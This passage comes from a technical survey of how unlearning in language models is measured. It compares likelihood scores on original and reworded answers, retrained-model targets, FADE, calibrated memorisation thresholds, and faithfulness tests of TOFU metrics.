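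The comparison with the retrained model matters most because it accounts for lucky guesses like "English". If the NPO replies were only guesses, they should have been about as close to the originals as the retrained model's replies. However, a judge of similarity may also rate replies higher for shared phrasing, so the gap doesn't translate directly into a number of retained facts.

They also tracked the log-probabilities of the three groups during training. With both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable alternatives at first became more likely while the reference answers became less likely. Under gradient ascent, the alternatives later collapsed along with the rest of the model, which eventually answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Under NPO, the alternatives stayed high. The formula suggests that this is because NPO pushes in the same direction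 as gradient ascent but weakens as the reference answer becomes unlikely, so it tends to stop at the stage where "She" has replaced "Hsiao".

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the same shift one token at a time and call it a probability seesaw. They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on questions about invented people's private data. In Llama 2, which had several strong candidates, NPO moved the second-ranked token into first place, and the reply could still contain the private information. Gradient ascent went further and left the probability on random tokens. Gemma had put almost all the probability on one token, and unlearning spread it over random tokens.

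The difference between the two models fits the formula. If the target token has probability 0.90 and 100 other tokens have probability 0.001 each, the update pushes the other tokens equally and none becomes dominant. The squeezing effect therefore depends on whether the model already had another likely way to begin the answer. These comparisons of candidate tokens illustrate the pattern but don't measure how often it leads to a leaked fact.

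Li and colleagues' remedy is to unlearn the model's likely alternatives together with the reference answer. One version samples whole answers that are probable under the model and adds them to the forget set. Their judge found the resulting replies more natural and less similar to the originals than those of the rival methods, but the automatic scores hardly differed. For the one-billion-parameter Llama on the 10 per cent task, a composite forgetting score was 0.59 for this version, 0.58 for NPO with an added retain-set term, and 0.58 for the retrained model. Two of the composite's four components already use reworded correct answers, so scoring a fixed rewording can evidently miss the wording that the model has moved to.

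### The rewording looks forgotten and the trained wording remains

Using a paraphrase as the reference answer creates the opposite risk. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1 per cent of TOFU, then computed the benchmark's forget quality in two ways. The values are base-10 logarithms of the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model, so 0 means no detectable difference and −5 means a p-value of one in 100,000.

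| Answer wording used for the test | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| Reworded answers, before unlearning | −20.73 |
| Reworded answers, after gradient ascent | −5.03 |
| Original answers, after gradient ascent | −31.05 |

The unlearned model seems to have moved most of the way towards the retrained one when measured on the reworded answers, which TOFU uses by default. But it still gave the original answers to questions from the forget set word for word. For example, it repeated the original sentence about a florist and a game developer when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. An answer-by-answer comparison showed that the reworded answers had similar losses under both models, while the original answers had a loss near zero only under the unlearned model. Forget quality also dropped when the researchers repeated the switch to the original wording on the 10 per cent task.

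Two details weaken the contrast. A value of −5.03 is better but still fails the test, because it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, low enough to reject the hypothesis that the two models behave alike. The value of −31.05 is also hard to take literally. The task has 40 questions, and an exact version of the test on 40 values per model can't go below about −22.7, so the figure probably comes from an approximation or from more than one value per question. Neither detail affects the main evidence that the model recited the answers. Cho and colleagues conclude that no fixed list of answers is enough and propose FADE, which compares the whole output distributions of the two models.

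#### A paraphrase starts low

Scores on reworded answers could mislead because fine-tuning on TOFU teaches a model the exact wording of an answer much more firmly than the fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU's question-answer pairs and scored it before any unlearning. The probability was 0.99 on the trained pairs and 0.12 on unseen paraphrases. Training on several paraphrases of each pair raised the probability on unseen paraphrases only to 0.16. The paraphrases also changed the questions, so part of the drop may come from that.

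A score that starts at 0.12 has little room to fall. The retrained Llama in Yu and colleagues' table scored 0.124 on the original wording. That was a different model, but its score shows that 0.12 is ordinary for a model that never saw the facts. Modest unlearning could therefore bring the reworded score down to the retrained level while the score on the trained sentence barely changes.

The low start also changes the meaning of a result that seems to show retained knowledge. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built UGBench, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning extends beyond the exact training examples. On the 1 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, they measured the average probability of reworded answers after six existing methods:

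| Method | Probability of a reworded answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.095 |
| Logit difference (ULD) | 0.099 |
| NPO | 0.107 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.115 |
| Task vectors | 0.135 |
| DPO, trained on "I don't know" replies | 0.175 |

These numbers don't establish their conclusion that unlearned models can still recall paraphrased answers, because there is no retrained model for comparison. In another UGBench test, on a reworded version of the same task, a retrained model scored 0.155. Only DPO is above that level, though the comparison is rough because the two tests may not score the same answer strings. Even PERMU, which Wang, Jing and colleagues designed to suppress all tokens related to the answer, left the reworded answers at 0.091, barely below gradient ascent. Much of the remaining likelihood is probably what any fluent sentence about the right topic would get.

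### Which wording to score

A small example shows how the options differ. Suppose the trained answer about Hsiao has 20 tokens, and a researcher also scores "She mainly writes in English." (6 tokens) and "Her books are usually in English." (7 tokens). One unlearned model has switched to the first of these rewordings, as in the case that Li and colleagues found. Another still recites the trained sentence and does poorly on everything else, like the model that Cho and colleagues tested. The numbers are invented:

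| Score | Before unlearning | Switched wording | Still recites | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "She mainly writes in English." | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| "Her books are usually in English." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
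| Highest of the three | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the sequence probabilities | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| "English" after "She writes in" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

#### The trained wording

Scoring the forget set's original wording is the most sensitive test for recitation, and for copyrighted text or private records the exact wording may be what matters. In the example, this score detects the model that still recites the answer but misses the one that has switched to another wording. Gradient ascent and NPO also train against this exact string, so a low likelihood on it is the weakest evidence of forgetting among these scores.

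#### One paraphrase

Scoring a paraphrase of the reference answer tests whether the model's knowledge extends beyond the trained sentence, and most unlearning methods don't train against the paraphrase directly. Dorna and colleagues include this score in their framework as "Paraphrased Probability". It is one of the four memorisation measures they use to rank unlearning methods, where others use the probability of the original wording. In their tests, however, the score on the original wording better separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not.

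The result depends heavily on the choice of paraphrase. In the example, the model that has switched scores 0.90 on "She mainly writes in English." and the retrained model scores 0.25, which shows that the first model has not forgotten. On "Her books are usually in English." the scores are 0.30 and 0.20, which looks like a near success. The model that still recites scores below the retrained model on both paraphrases, so either one would wrongly suggest that it has forgotten.

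A paraphrase also stops being an independent test once a method trains on paraphrases. One version of Li and colleagues' method adds likely answers to the forget set, and these may well include the evaluator's wording or something close to it. Evaluators can guard against this by writing their paraphrases separately and keeping them out of the training data.

#### The mean of several paraphrases

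Averaging makes the score depend less on one unlucky choice of wording, but it dilutes a leak that occurs in a single wording. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 0.42 for the model that has switched and 0.41 for the one that still recites, about twice the retrained model's 0.20. With 20 wordings and one leak, the difference would be much smaller. The geometric mean nearly erases the difference even with three wordings, at 0.25 and 0.24 against 0.20, because a single suppressed wording pulls the mean down.

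The mean is better suited to measuring how consistently the model can produce the fact across different phrasings. A model that gives the fact in every phrasing has a higher mean than one that can only reproduce a single sentence.

#### The maximum

The highest score across the tested wordings shows an auditor whether any of them survived unlearning, and it detects incomplete forgetting in both unlearned models in the example. The tested wordings have to include the trained one, or the highest score would miss the model that still recites it.

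Adding wordings also raises the maximum score, even for a model that never saw the fact, because each one is another chance to score high by luck. Researchers therefore need to score the retrained model on the same strings. A wordy paraphrase can also get the highest score just because its phrasing is fluent. Researchers can avoid this by computing the probability of only the fact tokens in each wording and then taking the maximum.

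#### The sum

The summed sequence probability of the correct wordings estimates how often the model outputs the fact, so it comes closest to what a user would experience. Each wording has to be a complete answer, including the end-of-answer token, or the sum would count some replies twice. In the example, the sum separates the retrained model from the other three by a factor of more than a thousand. It is less useful for comparing knowledge between models, because it also depends on how each model tends to phrase and finish its answers.

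Nobody has a full list of the acceptable wordings of an answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues make this point about synonyms of short options, and whole sentences can be reworded in even more ways. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier version of the problem, in which a reply counts if it differs from the memorised text by only a few tokens. Even then, a 50-token passage with a vocabulary of 32,000 has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. The total probability could be estimated by sampling instead, but a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

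One method uses beam search to find likely continuations that are close to the original text. At each position, the program keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. Because these are exact probabilities of different strings, their sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all such continuations. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it recovered 89.4 per cent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

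Counting near-identical versions of the text can make a large difference. For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B reproduced the exact text with a probability of 0.143, and including two near-identical versions raised this to 0.358. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, while the near-identical versions had a combined probability of more than 0.85. Including near-identical versions also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.001, from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

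These models had not undergone unlearning. Closeness in tokens is also the wrong criterion for a short fact. Replacing "English" with "French" changes one token and makes the answer wrong, while "She mainly writes in English." differs from the trained sentence at almost every token but is correct. A researcher could use the same search but start from the question and add up the probabilities of the candidates that state the fact. The total would still be a lower bound. A low total would be weaker evidence of forgetting than a high total would be of retention, because the search may have missed a wording.

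#### A short answer with only the fact

The last option is to remove most of the phrasing from the reference answer and score only the key word, such as "English". Scoring it directly after the question works poorly for a model that has learned to answer in full sentences, because its answers are likely to start with "Hsiao" or "She". "English" might have a probability of 0.001 there even before unlearning, and the model would again seem ignorant because other wordings are more likely. Supplying a neutral opening such as "She writes in" solves this by fixing how the answer begins.

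Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the gain is substantial. They tested on TOFU and also on a set of invented family relations and biographies, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". In the latter, they scored only the missing part of the fact given the rest of the sentence. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.95 on the trained sentences and 0.47 on new wordings, or 0.68 on new wordings if it had trained on several wordings of each fact. On TOFU, where they scored whole answers, the corresponding figures were 0.99, 0.12 and 0.16. The two datasets differ in more than the scoring, but a starting score of 0.47 leaves much more room to observe forgetting than one of 0.12.

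A neutral opening can miss a fact that the model still recites. In the example, the model that still recites gives "English" a probability of 0.15 after "She writes in", lower than the retrained model's 0.30, even though it produces the fact whenever it starts its usual sentence. Scoring the fact after the trained opening as well would reveal the recitation, as Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Al-Kuwaiti's name did.

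Short reference answers work well for names, dates and places, which have few correct forms, but poorly for explanations. No single word can state how an author's childhood influenced her novels, and any short version of that answer would be only one of many possible paraphrases.

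## Deciding how low is low enough

A likelihood score should not have to reach zero, because a model retrained without the forgotten data still gives the forgotten answers some probability. Much of a TOFU answer can be copied from the question or guessed. Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 on ROUGE before Maini and colleagues trained it on TOFU, and 0.87 afterwards. So about half of the trained model's overlap with the reference answers required no knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors.

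### The retrained model's score as the target

Scoring only the fact tokens removes most of the effect of grammar and copying, but a model can still guess the fact. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* reports these scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. All the unlearning methods listed here except NPO combine a version of gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Weighted gradient ascent puts the most weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Entropy weighting, the paper's own method, puts the most weight on tokens where the model's probability is spread over many alternatives.

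| Model | Forget 10% | Forget 5% | Forget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Retrained | 0.415 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.526 | 0.561 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| Entropy weighting | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.418 |

A score of 0.578 seems high if the target is zero. If the target is the retrained model's 0.415, gradient ascent has covered 70 per cent of the distance:

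$$\frac{s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{retrained}}}=\frac{0.957-0.578}{0.957-0.415}=0.70.$$

On the 5 per cent split, the same calculation gives 1.13, so gradient ascent overshot the retrained model. Ranking these methods from lowest score to highest would put gradient ascent first on that split, ahead of entropy weighting, which ended much closer to the retrained model.

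A method that matches the retrained model's score on one split may not match it on another. Weighted gradient ascent ended within 2 per cent of the retrained score on the 10 per cent split but 30 per cent above it on the 5 per cent split. Entropy weighting stayed within about 5 per cent on all three splits. But the researchers chose each method's settings partly by forget quality, which requires a retrained model. A developer without one would have had less help deciding when to stop.

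The retrained model's 0.415 is an average over tokens, and the later tokens of a name raise it because they are easy to predict. The model would not necessarily state the fact four times in ten.

The choice of distance measure also matters. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* uses the relative difference from the retrained score, which can't exceed 100 per cent for a model that forgets too much. A model that gave every fact token zero probability would get 100 per cent, a better result than the 143 per cent of TNPO, which barely forgot anything on the 1 per cent split. The logarithm of the ratio of the model's score to the retrained score treats half and double the target as equally large errors, and its size grows without limit as the model's score approaches zero.

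A target from one paper is also unsafe to use in another. Dorna and colleagues combine extraction strength, exact memorisation, the probability of a reworded answer and the truth ratio into a forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge. Their retrained model scores 0.31 on the 10 per cent task. Li and colleagues use the same method with a Llama model of the same size and report 0.58 for their retrained model. Dorna and colleagues rescale their measurements by the original model's values, which may explain part of the gap. A researcher who aimed for 0.31 in Li and colleagues' set-up would stop unlearning with much of the knowledge still in the model.

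### When the score falls too far

A model can get a perfect forgetting score even when it has stopped producing sentences. After gradient ascent, a model tested by Li and colleagues answered a question about the parents of the author Takashi Nakamura by repeating "always". The reference answer was that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. Probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio, which are all based on the reference answer, were each 0.00, the best possible score (the truth ratio had been inverted so that zero was best). Li and colleagues caught the failure by using a language model to grade how natural each reply was.

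Such a model also assigns low likelihood to text other than the forgotten fact. Cho and colleagues took the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a professional videographer", a retrained model's most likely guess, and measured its total negative log-probability under five unlearned models. It was 1.2 under that retrained model and 1,856 after gradient ascent. A random string of about 14 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 would score only about 165. Gradient ascent had made a harmless guess far less likely than a random string of tokens, so the forgotten answer's low likelihood is poor evidence that unlearning suppressed that fact specifically.

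A model that collapses like this can still rank first on a benchmark. Dorna and colleagues gave gradient difference a forgetting score of 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. When they combined only forgetting and utility, gradient difference ranked first among eight methods with 0.87. The retrained model would get about 0.47 by the same formula. Although the retrained model is the standard of success, it would score below a method that overshot it, because the formula rewards every further drop.

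Adding a privacy score reverses the ranking. Gradient difference falls to last with 0.009, while SimNPO comes first with 0.53. SimNPO's forgetting score of 0.32 is almost equal to the retrained model's. The privacy score is based on membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's confidence to infer whether it was trained on a given text. The attacker compares answers from the forget set with similar answers that were not in the training data. If the forgotten answers are much less likely than the unseen ones, the attacker can separate the two groups as easily as if they were much more likely, so over-forgetting reveals which data someone asked to delete.

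*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* reports a related measure that is negative when a method forgets too little and positive when it forgets too much. Gradient ascent scored −48.6, 3.1 and 18.7 on the 10, 5 and 1 per cent splits, and the fact-token scores show errors in the same directions. However, TNPO scored 28.2 on the 1 per cent split, suggesting too much forgetting, although its fact tokens had barely changed. That split is so small that neither measure should be used alone to judge a method.

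### Retrained models differ from one another

Maini and colleagues object to using absolute probability as a target. Two models trained on the retain set with different random seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither has seen the forgotten data. A test that required an unlearned model to match one of them exactly could reject the other.

The variation can be large for a single sentence. Cho and colleagues scored the videographer sentence under three retrained models that differed only in their seeds. The negative log-probabilities were 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4, which correspond to probabilities of 30, 6 and 0.2 per cent. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the researchers picked the sentence with the highest probability under the first model. For "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", the probabilities under the three models were 15,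 41 and 18 per cent.

Averaging over many questions reduces this noise. If each question's score varies independently between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 400 questions has a standard deviation of 0.01. But a change of seed may also shift all the scores in the same direction, for instance by making the model more confident in general, and averaging can't remove that shift. Maini and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for individual answers and small forget sets, and weaker for the average over a large forget set.

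For this reason, forget quality is based on truth ratios instead. It compares them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$ for a retrained Llama compared with one trained on everything, and 0.90 for Llama and Phi models trained on the same retain set. But the second comparison used questions both models had learned, so it doesn't show how much truth ratios vary between models that are guessing.

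The test also doesn't account for which question each value came from. Suppose a retrained model has truth ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 on two questions, and an unlearned model has 0.8 and 0.2. The distributions are identical, although the models' ratios differ on both questions. Averages have the same limitation, so an unlearned model's mean could match the retrained model's even though it still remembered 40 answers well.

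Comparing the models question by question avoids this, but it requires an estimate of the normal variation on each question. The invented scores below come from three retrained models and one unlearned model:

| Question | Retrained models | Unlearned model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre of an author's books | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.55 | Well outside the range |
| Occupation of an author's father | 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.55 | Within the range |

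The same score of 0.55 is suspicious for the genre but unremarkable for the occupation. Organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition proposed this kind of comparison with more than 500 copies of the models, which Maini and colleagues ruled out for language models because it would take too much compute. A handful is feasible on TOFU, where Dorna and colleagues report a 15-minute turnaround with their smallest model. Three seeds give only a rough range, but that is enough to show when two unlearning methods differ by less than two retrained models do.

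### Substitutes for a retrained model

Retraining even one copy of a large commercial model is infeasible. In *Position*, a paper on the meaning of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) recommend that researchers use the best available substitute and state what it fails to represent. They suggest repeating only the training stage that introduced the data to be forgotten, retraining a smaller model, or using the strongest checkpoint from before the model was trained on that data.

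#### The model before it learned the facts

If the developer saved an earlier checkpoint, using it requires no further training. It certainly lacks the facts, but it also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards. Before fine-tuning on TOFU, a model hasn't learned to answer in long sentences that start with the author's full name, so its score for the reference answer may be too low to serve as a target. An unlearned model that keeps this style from the retain set would then appear to retain more of the facts than it does. Scoring only the fact tokens after the trained opening reduces this problem. For data from early in pretraining, the checkpoint may be so much weaker that it can't produce the guesses a retrained model would.

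#### Invented control facts

A researcher can test the unlearned model on facts it was never trained on instead of finding another model. Dorna and colleagues created new fictitious authors using the same GPT-4 version and prompts that produced TOFU. The unlearned model scores both the forgotten and the new authors, so the comparison doesn't depend on a second model's style or seed.

The control scores are worth recording before unlearning as well as after it, as these invented figures show:

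| Model | Forget set | Control authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Forgotten | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Forgotten too much | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A collapsed model scores similarly on both groups, so it passes a test that measures only the difference between them after unlearning. The collapse is visible in the control score, which falls from 0.13 to 0.00.

Controls need to be as easy to guess as the facts they stand in for. If the invented authors write in obscure genres more often than the authors they stand in for, even a model trained on neither group will assign lower probability to answers about the invented authors. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly matched set is hard to build, and that some benchmarks correct for the mismatch with a retrained model, which brings back the original difficulty.

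#### Matched strings and a calibrated threshold

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Their subject is whether a model has memorised a text, not unlearning, but they too need to know how likely a string can be without the model having seen it. They score $N$ control strings that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but were not in the training data. The p-value of a candidate $s$ is

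$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}.$$

With 400 control answers and an accepted false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 20th-highest control score. An answer that scores above it is more likely than the model would usually make an answer it doesn't know. About 20 of 400 forgotten answers would exceed the threshold by chance, so if 60 did, the model would seem to still know around 40. With only 40 controls, the test can't support a false-positive rate below 1 in 41.

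Their experiment on OLMo 2 32B shows why the controls must match in length. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the continuation. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

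The probability thresholds differed even more. In one comparison, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while 0.0000089 was enough for a 50-token continuation. The geometric means per token are 0.995 and 0.79, so length normalisation doesn't produce a common threshold either.

For whole books, the researchers matched each title with a later book by the same author. The highest-scoring passages from these unseen books set probability thresholds between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ for 50-token passages under Llama 3.1 70B, or between 0.29 and 0.38 per token. The researchers first had to clean the controls, because new books can quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very probably seen. Some texts have no good match. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so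 there is no new Sherlock Holmes story by him to use as a control. Looser controls, such as other mysteries, support only a more general claim.

An answer below the threshold may still be remembered. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues make no claim about such strings, because a model may store a text in a form that the chosen prompt doesn't bring out. Gradient ascent also lowers the likelihood of the answers to be forgotten but not of their controls, so a model could pass this test by overshooting. Counting the answers that fall below nearly all their controls, as well as those above nearly all of them, would detect this.

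### Comparing everything the models might reply

FADE, the measure that Cho and colleagues propose, uses the models' own replies instead of a reference answer. They sample 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, then score every answer under both. With $r$ for the retrained model and $u$ for the unlearned one, the measure is

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\!\left[\ln\frac{r(x)}{u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim u}\!\left[\ln\frac{u(x)}{r(x)}\right].$$

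The score is zero when the two models are identical. The first term grows when the unlearned model assigns low probability to replies that the retrained model tends to give. The second grows when the unlearned model produces replies that the retrained model would hardly ever give, such as the forgotten answer, a refusal or gibberish.

An invented example shows how FADE differs from the likelihood of the reference answer. Suppose the only possible replies are two wrong guesses, the true answer and gibberish, and the retrained model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, respectively.

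| Model | Wrong guesses | True answer | Gibberish | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 5.4 |
| True answer suppressed | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1.2 |
| Collapsed | 0.000001 each | 0.000001 | nearly 1 | 26.7 |
| Retrained | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The suppressed and collapsed models assign the same tiny probability to the true answer, but measured by FADE, one is closer to the retrained model than the original was, and the other is about five times as far away.

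Cho and colleagues found this kind of movement in practice. They used five methods to unlearn parts of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B. They took the FADE value between models retrained with different seeds as the realistic minimum, and no method came near it. NPO and a method that trains the model to prefer refusals mostly levelled off far above the minimum, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from the retrained model as unlearning continued. Inverted hinge loss, another likelihood-lowering method, seemed nearly perfect on the 10 per cent task when measured by forget quality and model utility, but the model it produced answered the question about Hsiao's father by repeating "the".

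The result was more uniform for image generators. When the task was to forget Monet's style, the distance from the retrained model rose from 84 before unlearning to between 172 and 335 afterward, depending on the method. Two retrained models were only 0.27 apart. All four methods also moved the model further from the retrained one when the task was to forget Picasso's or Van Gogh's style.

Researchers can't tell from FADE alone why two models differ. The refusal-trained model sometimes replied "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", to which the retrained model assigned a negative log-probability of 45.8. It assigned only 4.1 to "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is an accountant". Both occupations are ordinary, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording. A harmless change of style can therefore raise FADE as much as a leak, and a researcher has to read the replies to tell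 which has happened. FADE also requires a retrained model, so an auditor without one can't use it.

### The dispute over the target

All these comparisons assume that an unlearned model should resemble one that never saw the data. Yoon, Jun and No defend that assumption and want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. One common version of their definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one person's data. For every set of outcomes $A$, it requires

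$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained}\in A]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. If the outcomes are replies, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2 and $\delta$ is zero, an answer that the retrained model gives 10 per cent of the time must have a probability between 5 and 20 per cent after unlearning. A lower value violates the definition just as a higher one does. The probabilities also cover the randomness of training, so the standard allows for differences between seeds.

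Their main argument is that data can influence a model well beyond the answers it contains. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use and then has to remove them. The model might refuse every question in that dataset and still solve other problems better because it was trained on those solutions. It could keep this benefit even if it assigned the original solutions a low likelihood. Poisoned training data, which someone has planted to change a model's behaviour, poses the same problem, because the harm comes from the behaviour rather than from any string the model might repeat.

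The opposing view is that people who ask for deletion mostly care about exposure. Someone whose phone number is in the training data wants the model not to reveal it, but a retrained model may still produce the number if another page in the retain set contains it. If no page does, the model may invent a wrong one. Some requests also don't define a forget set. For example, a developer who wants a model to withhold help with weapons can't name the documents to remove.

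One way to set the threshold is to start from an acceptable risk. Suppose users might send a million queries, and the developer accepts a 1 per cent chance that any reply contains a number the model was meant to forget. The number's sequence probability must then be about $10^{-8}$ or lower. That is a normalised score of 0.16 for a 10-token number and 0.63 for a 40-token record, so the per-token target needn't be close to zero. The calculation covers one exact string and one prompt, and an attacker may try many prompts.

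The two standards can give very different results for the same book. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* by their calibrated threshold, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Most of the book therefore already passes if the aim is to keep passages out of replies, but not if the aim is to remove the book's influence.

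For easily guessed facts, a strict limit on disclosure would require a lower probability than a retrained model gives. For example, a retrained model may give "English" a probability of 0.30 as the language an author writes in. Pushing the probability below that limit can itself disclose something, because an attacker who can read the model's probabilities could try a list of languages and notice that the most obvious one is strangely unlikely. Resembling a retrained model therefore has some value even to someone who cares only about disclosure.

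Yoon, Jun and No accept that preventing disclosure is useful and often sufficient. They object when a paper claims to remove the influence of data but offers only a falling score as evidence. Their argument about terminology shows what evidence each claim needs, though it can't settle which goal a regulator or a user should prefer. A claim of deletion needs a retrained model or a declared substitute as the target, and scores above or below that target should both count as errors. A claim of low risk needs a stated number of attempts, a range of prompts and wordings, and a limit on how often the answer may appear.

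## Testing the score on models whose knowledge is known

Developers can't use a newly unlearned model to check whether the likelihood score is trustworthy, because nobody knows which facts the model still contains. Researchers can instead train some models on a set of facts and others without them, then check whether the score is higher for the models trained on the facts.

The usual summary of such a test is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of models trained on the facts that score above it against the share of the other models that do. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group. Perfect separation gives 1, and a score no better than chance gives 0.5. Suppose three models trained on the facts score 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15, and three others score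 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the top model scored 0.41 instead of 0.90.

### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues call this property of a metric its faithfulness. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using the 400 questions in TOFU's 10 per cent task. Every model learned about the 180 authors in the retain set. What they added for the other 20 authors varied:

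| Models with the facts | Models without the facts |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing |
| The same questions with reworded answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

They trained each version at five learning rates and saved it after 5 and 10 passes through the data, which gave 30 models in each pool.

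The variety makes the test harder to pass by accident. A model that learned the same facts from a biography would get a low score if the metric detected only TOFU's exact wording. If the metric responded to TOFU's style, training a model on wrong answers in that style would give it a high score.

Answer probability had a faithfulness of 0.82, meaning that it put about 740 of the 900 possible pairs of models in the right order. This AUC doesn't show which models probability misranked. If probability had ranked all the question-trained models correctly and done no better than chance on the biography-trained ones, the AUC would have been 0.83, but other patterns could give the same result.

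The table also includes results from two further tests, quantisation and relearning. The overall score combines all three.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
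| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack on the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Paraphrased probability and the truth ratio both use the probability of a reworded correct answer. Paraphrased probability, which uses it alone, had the lowest faithfulness of the 12 metrics tested, at 0.71, while the truth ratio, which divides it by the sum of the correct and wrong answers' probabilities, had the highest, at 0.95. The membership attack shows a similar gain over the probability score. It uses the same loss but compares the forgotten answers with answers about authors the model never saw, and its faithfulness was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the probability score.

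Both comparisons use scores from a single model, so they probably cancel out differences in general confidence between models. A model trained for ten passes at a high learning rate may give any TOFU-like sentence a high probability, whether or not it learned the facts. If it didn't learn them, its absolute score can still look like knowledge, but it won't favor the right answer over a wrong one.

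Small differences in the faithfulness column mean little. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.055 by a standard formula. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the models are independent and each training run produced two of them. The gap between probability and ROUGE could easily be chance, but the gap between probability and the truth ratio is less likely to be.

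Some of the 160 errors may also be due to wrong labels, since a model trained on the biographies five times at the lowest learning rate may have learned little from them. But the truth ratio ordered 95 per cent of the pairs correctly, so nearly all the models must have differed in some detectable way that plain probability often didn't reflect.

### Quantisation and relearning

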